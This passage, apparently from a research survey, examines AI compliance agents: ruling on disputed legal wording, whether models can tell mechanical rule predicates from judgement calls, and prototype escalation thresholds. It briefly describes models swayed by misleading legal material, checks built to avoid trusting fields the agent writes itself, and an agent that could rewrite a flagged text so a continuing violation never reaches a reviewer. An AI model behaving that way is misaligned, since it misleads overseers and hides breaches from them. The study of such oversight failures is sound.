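The firm could instead escalate the question these cases share, which is whether a sibling's sales job makes a conflict material. Someone with authority, such as the general counsel, would decide it once, and the agent would record the ruling and apply it to later cases. If 500 such cases arise in a year, reviewing them at $60 each would cost $30,000. A single ruling could cost far less, even if the lawyer spent several days on it.

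A recorded ruling also lets the agent estimate its confidence on a more definite question: whether a new case falls under the ruling, rather than whether a conflict is "material" in the abstract. The firm can check the agent's judgment with the person who made the ruling. The ruling covers a brother in the same sales job, but a cousin on the company's board raises a new question, which the agent should escalate.

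A mistake in the ruling would affect every case. Suppose the ruling follows the seven lawyers, and the regulator has a 70% chance of eventually agreeing with them. The table compares applying this ruling to all 500 cases with sending each case to a reviewer from the same divided group.

| Policy | Wrong decisions if the regulator agrees with the majority (70%) | Wrong decisions if it agrees with the minority (30%) | Average |
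|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 150 | 350 | 210 |
| One ruling for all cases | 0 | 500 | 150 |

The single ruling produces fewer errors on average, but its bad outcome is much worse. A firm that could survive 350 errors but not 500, perhaps because the regulator treats a systematic breach more severely, might reasonably pay for individual reviews. Most firms would do better to reduce the damage from the bad outcome.

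One way is to choose the reading that would cost less if it were wrong, even if another reading has more votes. If an unnecessary notice costs $50 and a missing one costs $3,000, wrongly sending 500 notices costs $25,000 and wrongly sending none costs $1.5 million. The firm should therefore send the notice unless the chance that the duty applies is below about 2%, and it can decide this without knowing what "material" means. This doesn't work where both errors are serious, as when a privacy rule forbids naming the brother's employer.

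The firm should also find out whether a question is disputed before settling it. Separate reviewers can reveal a dispute by disagreeing. If reviewers generally split seven to three on a question, there is an 83% chance that five working independently will not all agree. Once the agent applies a ruling automatically, the firm loses this warning. So it makes sense to give the first few cases to several people who cannot see each other's answers, and to ask for a ruling if they differ. Recording the dissenters' reasons helps later, because a regulator would probably raise the same arguments.

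These experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether an agent would apply a recorded ruling properly. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated Spamann and Klöhn's test with a GPT model. Precedent appeared in 99% of the model's explanations, compared with 61% of the judges'. Policy appeared in none of the model's explanations and 16% of the judges'. Such a model would probably cite the firm's ruling every time, but might not recognize that a case falls outside the ruling's purpose.

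An agent might also follow a ruling that is wrong or out of date. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested how models respond to misleading legal material. On its measure of how well a model holds to what it already knows after reading such material, the reasoning model GPT-OSS 120B scored 43%, while Llama-3.1, a smaller model without special training in reasoning, scored 78%. The researchers suspect that reasoning models are better at justifying whatever they have read. An agent with the wrong ruling in its files might therefore repeat the same error in hundreds of cases, with a persuasive explanation each time.

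An agent could also make the opposite mistake and drift back to the usual reading when the firm's ruling departs from it. Arbel and Hoffman found a similar problem when they rewrote contracts to favour the other side, as the models were too slow to change their predictions. Before relying on a ruling, a firm can test for both problems by giving the agent some cases with the ruling, some with its opposite and some with an expired version.

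Each ruling needs a record of who made it, the facts it applied to, the version of the rule it interprets and every case that relied on it. With this record, the firm can suspend the ruling and reopen those cases if the regulator later disagrees, without searching a year of files for them.

The general counsel's decision settles what the firm will do, but the regulator or a court may still read the rule differently, even if the decision is carefully recorded. Parties to a contract can agree in advance on who decides, and Arbel and Hoffman propose "choice of model" clauses that name an AI system whose reading will carry weight in a dispute. A firm has no such agreement with its regulator, so when a question affects hundreds of cases, asking the regulator may be the most valuable escalation.

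## Can a model tell which rules need judgement?

Before a firm can ask its general counsel to rule on disputed wording, it has to know which wording needs a ruling. The main alternative to a single confidence threshold therefore sorts a rule's predicates before the agent answers any of them. Code decides the predicates that a fixed check can settle, such as whether three business days have passed, and a model or a person decides the rest.

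Rhodes calls a predicate decidable if a fixed procedure, applied to the stated facts, gives the exact answer without interpretation. A duty to keep logs for 24 months is decidable, but a duty to make an "adequate" disclosure is not. Decidability doesn't depend on difficulty. Checking two years of logs may take all day without requiring any judgement. The case of the adviser who owns half of the fund company still takes judgement, even though it is easy.

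*Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on finding failures in the records of AI agents, recommends the same division, with code checking things like file formats and a model assessing things like subjective language. But someone still has to sort the rules, and a firm with thousands of them will be tempted to give that job to a model too.

### Two ways to sort a predicate wrongly

In Rhodes's terms, a firm over-claims when it gives code a predicate that needs judgement, and under-claims when it sends a mechanical predicate to a model or a person. For example, a firm over-claims if its code treats every conflict below a fixed dollar amount as immaterial. The code returns only yes or no, without a confidence score that could trigger a review, so no reviewer sees the cases it gets wrong. Under-claiming is easier to notice because the firm can count the reviews it pays for.

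The two errors can cost the same. If the code wrongly clears 20 of 1,000 cases and each mistake costs $3,000, the firm loses $60,000. Paying a person $60 to check the deadline in all 1,000 cases also costs $60,000. The firm can see the cost of the reviews in its budget, but it may not find out about the missed notices until a regulator checks its files.

### How four models sorted 832 predicates

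Rhodes gave 832 predicates to Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Of these, 231 came from regulatory text: 175 from the EU AI Act and 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers. Another 73 came from the rules of a credit agent in use, and 328 were invented. The last 200 were clear-cut cases from two benchmarks, one of instructions that a program can check and the other of open-ended tasks. Each model was given a fixed definition and labelled one predicate at a time as decidable or as a matter of judgement. Repeats with other instructions and wordings brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

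Rhodes measured how well each pair of models agreed with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the regulatory text, for example, GPT-4o labelled 41 predicates decidable. Llama labelled 145 decidable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The models agreed on those 39 and on 84 that both labelled as needing judgement, or 53.2% of the total. If each model had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 41.8%, so kappa is (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20.

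The models agreed much less on regulatory text (kappa of 0.20 to 0.50) than on the clear-cut cases (0.92 to 0.99). At least one model dissented on 65% of the predicates from the AI Act and 52% of those from FINRA.

Llama accepted nearly everything that GPT-4o accepted. Given how many predicates each model labelled decidable, their kappa could not have exceeded 0.23. They seem to disagree mainly about where to draw the line, and much less about which predicates are the more mechanical ones. If GPT-4o were always too strict, a firm could allow for that. But the direction of the errors changed with the text:

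| Model | Regulatory text: judgement labelled decidable | Regulatory text: decidable labelled judgement | Credit agent's rules: judgement labelled decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulation but the least cautious on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes's explanation is that database field names in the agent's rules, such as "customer_consent_logged", make a judgement look like a look-up. Extra reasoning did not help the study's only reasoning model, a small one with 14 billion parameters. It wrongly labelled 92% of the judgement predicates in the agent's rules as decidable.

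The models may have disagreed because many of these predicates really are borderline. Rhodes counters that a model that recognised this would hedge, whereas these models contradicted one another confidently. This argument is weak because the instructions forbade hedging. A test that used fixed templates to change only the wording around each predicate gives better evidence. Opus changed its label on 33% of the contested predicates and 5% of the undisputed ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. Sonnet's rates were nearly the same for both groups, and Llama changed its label more often on the undisputed predicates.

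### When all four models agree

A cautious firm might use code to evaluate a predicate only if every model classifies it as decidable. The four models unanimously classified 33 of the regulatory predicates as decidable, and 32 of those were, a precision of 97%. But the regulatory text contained 153 decidable predicates, so this method found only 21% of them. The firm would still pay for a model or a person to evaluate the other 79%.

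On the credit agent's rules, the four models unanimously accepted 41 predicates, but seven of these needed judgement, so precision fell to 83%. Claude Opus on its own also wrongly accepted seven, and these must be the same seven because a unanimous label requires Opus's vote. Requiring the other three models to agree therefore removed none of Opus's mistakes, just as the agreement gate for legal citations missed the errors that both of its models made.

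The fall from 97% to 83% comes from one error in 33 and seven in 41, so chance may explain part of it. It also depends on how Rhodes counted 20 predicates that the agent's own rule-set marks for both a fixed check and a judgement. Rhodes counted all 20 as judgement, which is reasonable, since code alone can't settle a predicate that is partly a judgement. If they count as decidable instead, only four judgement predicates remain, of which Opus accepted one. The unanimous labels would then be at least 98% precise.

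### What more detailed instructions change

The models might only have needed a better definition, so Rhodes wrote longer instructions with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of contested predicates fell from 65% to 34% on the AI Act and from 52% to 32% on FINRA guidance, but stayed at 33% on the credit agent's rules.

The longer instructions led the models to agree unanimously on 71 regulatory predicates they had previously disagreed on, but they were right on only 58% of them. A majority vote under the short definition had been right on 49% of the same predicates, so accuracy improved, but by much less than agreement. Labelling all 71 decidable would have been correct for 75% of them.

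Of these 30 errors, 29 were under-claims, so the longer instructions would have wasted reviews without hiding many violations. The result also depended on the examples. When Rhodes swapped the eight worked examples for eight equally correct ones, the models settled a partly different set of predicates and were right on 76% of them. A firm that rewrites its prompt until its models agree therefore still needs labels from people to find out whether the models agree on the right answer.

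### Testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes then tested the code itself instead of relying on labels. In the simplest version, a model writes the check that a predicate implies, and the firm accepts it if its verdicts match those of a model acting as judge. Of 173 predicates from the AI Act, 43 passed, and 79% of these were decidable. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so a check that always returned that verdict would also have passed. Of the other 27, 67% were decidable, only slightly more than the 62% among all predicates whose verdicts varied. Code can match a judge's verdicts well even when the question isn't mechanical, and it also repeats whatever the judge overlooks.

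*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses agreement with a model judge as the last of several tests for policies translated into code. In an earlier test, a model describes each coded rule without seeing the original, and the system compares the description with the original. These tests can show that the code matches a model's reading of the policy, but Rhodes's result suggests that they can't show whether the policy was suitable for code.

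Rhodes's replacement, called COVER (corroborate-then-verify), works as follows:

1. Nominate. Predicates that all the models call decidable go to the front of the queue. The others follow if the budget allows.
2. Write a check. A model names the facts that the check needs, called slots, and writes a rule over them in code. For the disclosure deadline, the slots could be the date the firm learned of the conflict and the date it sent the notice, and the rule would count the business days between them.
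3. Test the structure. COVER rejects a check that merely repeats the question. A check on materiality with the single slot "conflict is material" would leave the whole judgement to the model that fills the slot.
4. Test the source of the facts. The slots must come from attested fields, which the surrounding computer system records and the agent cannot write. A mail server's timestamp qualifies, but the agent's own note that it sent the notice does not.
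5. Test sensitivity. Changing a fact must change the verdict on at least one record. If the sending date moves from Tuesday to Friday, a notice that was on time should become late.
6. Test rewording. Fixed templates reword each record, and the verdict must stay the same on a set share of the records.
7. Admit or escalate. Code takes over the predicate if its check passes every test. If a field is missing or the code crashes, COVER escalates the predicate.

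The test of sources catches mistakes that unanimous models are especially likely to make. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to record a customer's consent unless the customer has given it explicitly. A check could read the consent field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the check would only confirm what the agent recorded. COVER therefore sends the predicate to a judge.

Rhodes ran COVER on the credit agent's 73 predicates with 36 invented records of its actions:

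| Method | Predicates given to code | Of these, needing judgement | Decidable predicates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous labels | 41 | 7 | 34 of 49 |
| COVER | 20 | 3 | 17 of 49 |

COVER rejected five of the seven predicates that the models unanimously mislabelled, but it also halved the number of decidable predicates given to code. Its precision was 85%, compared with 83% for unanimous labels. Picking 20 of the 41 unanimous predicates at random would have let through 3.4 errors on average, so COVER's three errors are hardly an improvement. On the half of the predicates that Rhodes held out for testing, COVER admitted ten with one error, while unanimous labels admitted 19 with two. COVER missed Rhodes's target, which was to beat the precision of unanimous labels while saving a similar number of judge calls.

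A check can also pass every test but cover only part of its predicate. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and its code checked only one. Deciding whether code captures a whole predicate is itself a judgement, so a person should compare each admitted check with the rule.

### Why repeated sampling misses judgement

In Rhodes's sampling test, mentioned earlier, variation in a model's repeated readings of the same facts did not show which predicates needed judgement. The test covered the 20 predicates that had got far enough through COVER, of which 13 were decidable and seven needed judgement. The model read 12 records for each predicate, with randomness turned up. Rhodes combined the results in ten ways, and none separated the two groups (AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.48). Nine of the 13 decidable predicates and five of the seven judgement ones gave perfectly consistent readings.

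One of the judgement predicates was whether the agent had given advice on restructuring a debt. Deciding what counts as advice takes judgement, but the model gave the same answer every time. The sample is small, and Rhodes notes that the strict output format may have left the model little room to vary its answers.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) also warns that a model can look reliable by repeating the same wrong answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that uncertainty scores were lower on underspecified questions than on questions the models answered wrongly, partly because a generic answer can fit several readings of a question. The models almost never asked for clarification.

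Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that comparing several models can expose some of these confident errors. When one model's answers were consistent, different models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones. This comparison would not have caught the seven judgement predicates in the credit agent's rules that all four models accepted.

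### Trying a rule on cases

A model may do better if it applies a rule to specific cases instead of classifying the rule in the abstract. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on free speech and asked people how each one applied to 20 real controversies. If a share x of readers thinks the policy permits a case, the disagreement score is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.84 for a seven-to-three split, and 1 for an even split.

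The researchers then had a model play readers with different backgrounds, and the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. When they asked a model directly how ambiguous each policy was, the correlation was much weaker, even when the prompt told the model to imagine how people might disagree. A correlation of 0.48 on 20 policies is too weak to sort rules automatically, but it could help a firm decide which rules its lawyers should read first.

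A firm could also learn from past disputes. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (Hall and Paschal, 2026) studied prediction markets, where people bet on events and sometimes dispute who won. GPT-4.1 graded 10,000 sets of market rules on ten kinds of flaw, such as a vague question or no named source for the result. A separate program then learned from real disputes how to weigh the grades. Given a disputed market and an undisputed one, the program picked the disputed market about three times in four.

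Language models did far worse without that training. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four models 12 worked examples and the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. The models predicted disputes with 40% to 57% accuracy, when guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting news reports. Hall and Paschal's result suggests that the wording does help predict disputes, though GPT-4.1 may have remembered some of them. A firm that keeps records of its contested cases could train a similar program to flag unclear rules.

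### How far to trust Rhodes's results

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and the version of Sonnet that Rhodes used is no longer available. Current models may sort predicates better. The small reasoning model's results are weak evidence for or against this.

The labels that Rhodes counted as correct for the regulatory text came from another model. As a check, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules into decidable and judgement rules without seeing any model's answers. The models again agreed poorly with one another (kappas of 0.34 to 0.48), but this time they all leaned in the same direction. They labelled 45% to 85% of the decidable rules as judgement and only 3% to 18% of the judgement rules as decidable. Rhodes suggests that whole rules seldom reduce to one fixed check. The human labels support the finding that models disagree, but not the finding that they err in opposite directions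 on regulation.

The silent-error finding rests mainly on one credit agent and 24 judgement predicates, most of which its rule-set marks as mixed. Rhodes also works for Confidential Core AI, a company in this business, and may benefit from the conclusion that agents need a separate verifier. On the other hand, the paper reports that COVER missed its target and that one of its predictions failed.

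### Regulations written as code

People began turning laws into code long before language models could help. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) traces the practice from a 1986 Prolog version of the British Nationality Act to PolicyEngine-US, a model of US tax rules that experts maintain by hand. Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argue that only prescriptive rules are easy to turn into code and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker.

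People can also sort rules badly. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 small teams to turn part of US bankruptcy law into a program that advises debtors. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Part of the text was mechanical, requiring separate checks for fraud debts, family support and student loans. The text also let bankruptcy cancel these student loans only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship", a standard that courts interpret in two competing ways.

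Only two of the 15 programs got the mechanical part right. None of the nine teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous, and six of them asked users whether it applied to them. All six teams with a law student saw the problem, but five made the standard stricter so that they could code it. Many of the law students replaced a court's "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. One team told users to see a lawyer.

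Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 would have let court clerks record their program's output as the official outcome, but none of the law students would. The teams had at most five hours, so professionals would probably do better on the mechanical part. More time would not remove the temptation to turn a standard into a fixed rule, the same shortcut as treating every misstatement under 5% as immaterial.

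Checking code against other code also has limits. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) asked legally trained participants to turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Validating the code made their versions more alike, but difficulties in interpreting the Act remained.

Models translate law into code best when their work can be checked against known results. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) had models turn US tax forms into programs. The best model reached 66% accuracy on its own. Their system compared each cell of a form with tax returns that people had already completed, and repaired the code wherever the figures differed. It got every cell right on 51 new returns. Tax forms suit this method because they consist largely of arithmetic. A firm has no similar set of known results for checking how a model interprets the word "material".

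*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses code to represent the structure of a rule and a model to answer the questions of fact. For each provision, the code records when the provision applies, what counts as compliance and how it affects other provisions. In one Korean case, an agency passed personal images to contractors in June 2020 and disclosed this in October 2021. A model reading the law directly judged the agency compliant because it had disclosed the outsourcing. The coded version also checked when the disclosure took place, and found a violation. Across EU and Korean rules, the system scored 3.1 to 12.3 points higher than its competitors on F1, a measure that combines missed and false findings.

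While writing the code, however, the system scores conditions higher if they are concrete, answerable with yes or no, and free of vague language. This is sensible for a deadline, but for a standard it may reward the kind of hardening that the bankruptcy teams did by hand.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a more modest use of code for such provisions. Code can check that an analysis of a constitutional question discusses every right involved and takes the steps in order, without deciding whether the analysis is correct. A compliance agent could likewise refuse to file a memo on materiality that omits the size of the payment, but leave a person to decide whether the payment is material.

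A phrase in a rule can also seem to need judgement when it only lacks a definition. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) sorts stock exchange rules by whether software can test them. It classes one New York Stock Exchange rule as untestable because the phrase "core bond trading session" is not definite enough. If the exchange defines those hours elsewhere, looking them up would make the rule testable.

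### Sorting each predicate once

A firm can sort each predicate once and store the label, because by Rhodes's account, whether a predicate is decidable depends on the rule and not on the case. Rhodes nevertheless describes sorting as a decision that recurs on every action, too often for people to audit. At five minutes each, sorting 5,000 predicates would take one person about 417 hours, or ten working weeks. Amendments add to this work, and models cannot yet be relied on to help with them. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites a test in which models got only about half of single-step updates to German statutes exactly right.

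Two people should sort the predicates independently, since people also disagree about vagueness. In *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (2018), annotators marked vague words, and only 46% of the words chosen by at least two annotators were chosen by three or more. If the two people disagree about a predicate, the firm can treat it as a judgement until someone with authority settles it.

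For many standards, a firm can let code reject a case but not clear it. For example, code can reject a disclosure that doesn't name the adviser, because such a disclosure can't be adequate. A disclosure that does name the adviser may still be inadequate, so the code should pass it on to a model or a person.

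## Prototype compliance agents and how their thresholds performed

After a firm has sorted its predicates, it still needs software that sends the right cases to people. Four prototypes do this in different ways. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) puts two thresholds on a single score. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) uses no score and has a language model check each action against a list of rules. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) labels each task by whether the agent should escalate it. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) rates texts against Canadian, Quebec and international law.

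| Prototype | What it scores | Who set the threshold | What sends a case to a person | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atri | How well a clause matches a rule | A search over labelled cases, with a 2% error limit | A score between two thresholds | Contract clauses, 0.6% of them positive |
| Bandara and colleagues | Nothing | The developers, as a $10,000 limit on orders | A prohibited, irreversible or uncertain action | 40 runs of 4 scenarios |
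| Sarkar | The choice to answer or escalate, in training and testing | Nobody; the model learns from labels | The model's own choice, or a fixed rule | 12 tasks, then 8 |
| Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault | How compliant a text looks | The developers, at 0.80 | Three failed rewrites | 15 texts |

None of these tests measured how well reviewers handled the cases they received.

### Two automatic bands and a review band

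Atri's system compares a contract clause with a rule and gives the pair a score. It marks the clause as noncompliant if the score is low, marks it as compliant if the score is high, and sends it to a person if the score is in between. To set the two thresholds, Atri tried a grid of 20 by 20 values on validation cases, which are labelled cases set aside for tuning. Atri looked for the thresholds that automated the most cases while at most 2% of the automatic decisions were wrong. Atri did this for a plain version of the model and for a weighted version, which was trained with 200 times the usual weight on positives, the rare clauses that satisfy a rule.

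| Version | Automatic decisions wrong, validation | Automatic decisions wrong, test | Share automated, test | Wrong if one cut-off decides every test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.17% | 1.15% | 98.6% | 0.90% |
| Weighted | 0% | 3.18% | 96.6% | 3.02% |

In both versions, the error rate among cases outside the review band was higher than if a single cut-off had decided every case. The band is supposed to remove the hardest cases, so the rate should have been lower.

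The error rate may have risen partly because the review band removed clauses the model had labelled correctly, but this can't explain the whole rise. Suppose the plain version with a single cut-off gets 90 of 10,000 clauses wrong, and the review band removes 140 clauses. Even if the model had labelled all 140 correctly, the other 9,860 would contain 90 errors, a rate of 0.91%. A rate of 1.15% means about 113 errors, so at least 23 clauses got a wrong automatic label that the single cut-off would have got right.

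This can happen because the tuned thresholds can both fall on the same side of the single cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.50 and the review band runs from 0.20 to 0.30, a clause that scores 0.40 is noncompliant under the cut-off but automatically compliant under the tuned thresholds.

The thresholds also fitted the validation cases too closely, because Atri chose them from up to 400 pairs without a statistical bound of the kind described earlier. The validation set may have covered very few rules. Atri derived the yes-or-no labels from ratings in a dataset that Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *ACORD*. They built it from 114 queries written by lawyers and set aside 5% of the queries for validation. If Atri kept that split, the thresholds depended on about six queries.

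The labels also measure relevance rather than compliance. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate how relevant a clause was to a lawyer drafting a contract, and the annotators disagreed on 21% of the ratings. A relevant clause can still be non-compliant. For example, a clause that lets every employee read patient records is highly relevant to a rule on access to those records because it breaks the rule.

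*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often tuned thresholds fail on new cases. The researchers had 16 AI systems audit 750 clinical cases against written standards and state their confidence. For each system, they used half of the cases to tune a confidence threshold so that the system and its reviewers together would reach a target accuracy, assuming reviewers are right 90% of the time. A threshold passed if the other half gave statistical evidence that the target had been met. Only 46% passed, but 95% did when the researchers tuned for five points above the target.

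With a margin like this, people have to review more cases. At a target of 76%, GLM-5.2 sent only 11% of cases to people but failed the test, and it would have had to send 32% to pass. The number of reviews also depends on how well a system's confidence ranks its answers by how likely they are to be correct. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, but people had to check 39% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 30% of Sonnet 5's.

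### What a 2% error limit hides

Only about 0.6% of Atri's clauses were positive. A system that answered "noncompliant" every time would be 99.4% accurate, well within the 2% error limit, and would automate every case. This useless system would rank above both tuned ones on the criterion Atri's search used.

The next table converts Atri's results for a single cut-off into approximate counts for 10,000 clauses, 60 of them positive.

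| System | Positives found | False alarms | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Noncompliant" every time | 0 of 60 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Plain version | 12 of 60 | 35 | 0.9% |
| Weighted version | 58 or 59 of 60 | 280 | 3.0% |

Only the weighted version would help a firm find these clauses, and it alone exceeds the 2% error limit. That limit allows 200 errors in 10,000 clauses, more than three times the number of positives, so a system can miss every positive and still pass.

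Such a limit can be expensive. If these were the results of a payment screen, and each missed violation cost $30,000 and each blocked lawful payment cost $600, clearing everything would cost $1.8 million. The plain version would cost about $1.5 million. The weighted version would cost about $210,000, although its error rate is five times that of clearing everything.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) avoids the problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of error and minimising the number of cases the system escalates. With a 2% limit on each kind, a system could miss at most one of the 60 positives and raise at most 198 false alarms among the 9,940 negatives. A system that always answered "noncompliant" would fail this test, while the weighted version would come close to passing.

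Separate limits need much more data, however. Certifying a 2% limit on missed positives takes 149 positives without a miss, by the calculation in the theory section. If 0.6% of clauses are positive, a firm would have to label about 25,000 randomly chosen clauses to find that many. It could collect positives from old enforcement cases instead, but those may not resemble the ones it will see next.

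The review band can also make the automatic error rate look better than it should. Systems that abstain tend to send reviewers a disproportionate share of the rare class, in this case violations, according to earlier work cited in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024). This helps if reviewers are good at recognising violations. But it also leaves fewer violations among the automatic cases, so the error rate there can fall even if the model recognises none of those that remain.

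### Measuring the decision to escalate

Two figures describe how well an agent escalates. Escalation precision is the share of escalated cases that needed a person. Escalation recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated.

An escalation rule can have perfect precision but very poor recall. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent judged 60 cases and got 21 wrong. The paper's escalation rule flagged two cases, both of which the agent had gotten wrong, so its precision was 100%. But it missed the other 19 errors, so its recall was 2 in 21, or about 10%. The researchers chose the rule after seeing the agent's mistakes, so it might do worse on new cases.

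The fraud test counted a case as needing a person if the agent got it wrong. Sarkar instead labels every task according to whether the agent should escalate it, and training rewards the agent for matching the label. The tasks come from the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Sarkar generated the escalation tasks from five templates: requests to structure someone's taxes, demands for a guarantee, predictions of what the regulator will do, requests for a legal opinion, and questions that cite provisions which don't exist. These test whether an agent recognises types of request it should not handle, but not whether it recognises an unclear rule. No compliance professional checked the labels.

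Sarkar also added fixed rules that run outside the model. If an answer cites no provision, one rule blocks it and escalates the task. In a 12-task test that used a simple word-matching program instead of a language model, the fixed rules raised escalation recall from 0 to 0.67, or two of the three tasks that called for escalation. Unsafe actions fell from four to one.

Fixed rules give the same result every time, so the improvement on these tasks wasn't luck. But three tasks are very little evidence of how the agent would do on others. With two successes out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true recall runs from about 9% to 99%.

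Sarkar then tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on eight tasks, two of which called for escalation. There were two runs with nominally identical set-ups:

| Escalated correctly | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| After training for better answers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| After training to escalate correctly | Not tested | 1 of 2 |

Training for better answers seemed to make the agent worse at escalating in run A and better in run B, but each change amounted to one task. The runs used 10 and 20 training examples, so the training differed slightly. However, the model's results already differed before any training, with the same code, tasks and settings. This isn't surprising with only two tasks per test, because an agent with a true recall of 75% will get different results on two such tests more than half the time.

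The tests were small, but they exposed a problem with the fixed rules, which never fired in either run. The model attached a citation to every answer, so it never triggered the rule against uncited ones. Its score for citing real provisions was only 0.50 before training in run A and 0.38 in run B, so a rule that checked whether the cited provision exists might have fired.

Measuring recall properly takes far more cases. If true recall is about 80%, estimating it to within ten points takes about 60 cases that need escalation, or roughly 250 tasks in Sarkar's mix. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of purchasing agents, repeated each request 25 times. A single result still had a confidence interval about 20 points wide, so the researchers drew conclusions about a model only from pooled results.

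### A compliance score is not a confidence score

Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault have a language model rate texts from 0 to 1. A text with no identifiable violation gets 1.0, one with minor gaps gets 0.75, one that mixes good elements with clear breaches gets 0.5, and one with a grave violation gets 0. The agent passes texts that score above 0.80 and acts on the rest.

This number grades the text, but it doesn't measure how likely the grade is to be right. Three invented conflict notices illustrate the difference:

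| Notice to clients | Compliance score | Confidence in that score |
|---|---|---|
| States that the firm does not disclose conflicts | About 0 | High |
| Complete except for a required phone number | About 0.75 | High |
| Describes the brother's job as "a personal connection in the industry" | Perhaps 0.4, perhaps 0.9 | Low |

The 0.80 threshold flags the refusal and the missing phone number, though neither is in doubt. It flags the vague notice, which most needs a person's judgement, only if the model reads it strictly. Subtracting the score from 1 doesn't give the probability of a violation. The notice without the phone number would come out at 25%, even though it is certainly a violation.

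*Penumbra* marks a text as borderline when two models disagree about it. This disagreement is a more direct sign of doubt, but it missed most of the borderline texts in the experiment described earlier.

When a text scores low, the agent rewrites it up to three times and escalates to a person only if the score before each rewrite was 0.80 or lower. This makes sense for a badly worded policy that nobody has adopted yet, but it is dangerous when the text describes what an organisation is already doing. For example, one test text announces an embargo on medicines. The agent could delete the announcement and pass the new version without alerting a reviewer, even though the embargo continued.

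Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault evaluated only the scoring step. They used 15 short French texts about invented countries, written by a language model and labelled by the two researchers. The agent classified all 15 correctly, but with so few texts, its true accuracy could be as low as 80%.

The ten noncompliant texts scored between 0 and 0.05 and the five compliant ones between 0.90 and 0.98, so every threshold the researchers tried from 0.05 to 0.85 classified every text correctly. Because no text was borderline, the result provides almost no evidence about how well the 0.80 threshold works. When the agent rated one compliant text five times, the scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.95. If a text's scores varied that much around 0.80, the agent would pass it on some runs and flag it on others.

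The labels also conflict with the threshold. The researchers expected compliant texts to score 0.65 or higher, so the agent would still flag a compliant text that scored 0.70, even though that score would count as correct.

The agent may not be applying the law closely. Its library holds 13 legal instruments, but the scoring model receives the same summary, based on three passages, with every text it scores. The researchers point out that the violations were so blunt that a model could recognise them without any legal text.

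### An agent that checks its own actions

The prototype by Bandara and colleagues manages orders and supplies for a supermarket chain. Before each action, a language model reads the rules that apply, reasons about them in writing, and then proceeds, corrects its plan or escalates. The model should escalate if the action is prohibited or irreversible, or if it is unsure whether the rules allow the action. The only numerical thresholds are those written into the rules, such as a requirement that a person approve any order above $10,000.

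The researchers report 95% accuracy and no false escalations. These figures come from four scenarios, each run ten times with different wording:

| Scenario | Right decision | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| Place a $45,000 order | Escalate | 9 of 10 |
| Contact a supplier who is not on the approved list | Correct the plan | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 |

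All 19 escalations were correct, but 20 runs needed one. The missed case was the $45,000 order, more than four times the limit. One miss in 20 is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. None of the 20 runs that needed no escalation produced one, but the true rate of false escalations could still be as high as 14%. Ten wordings of one scenario also provide less evidence than ten different scenarios would.

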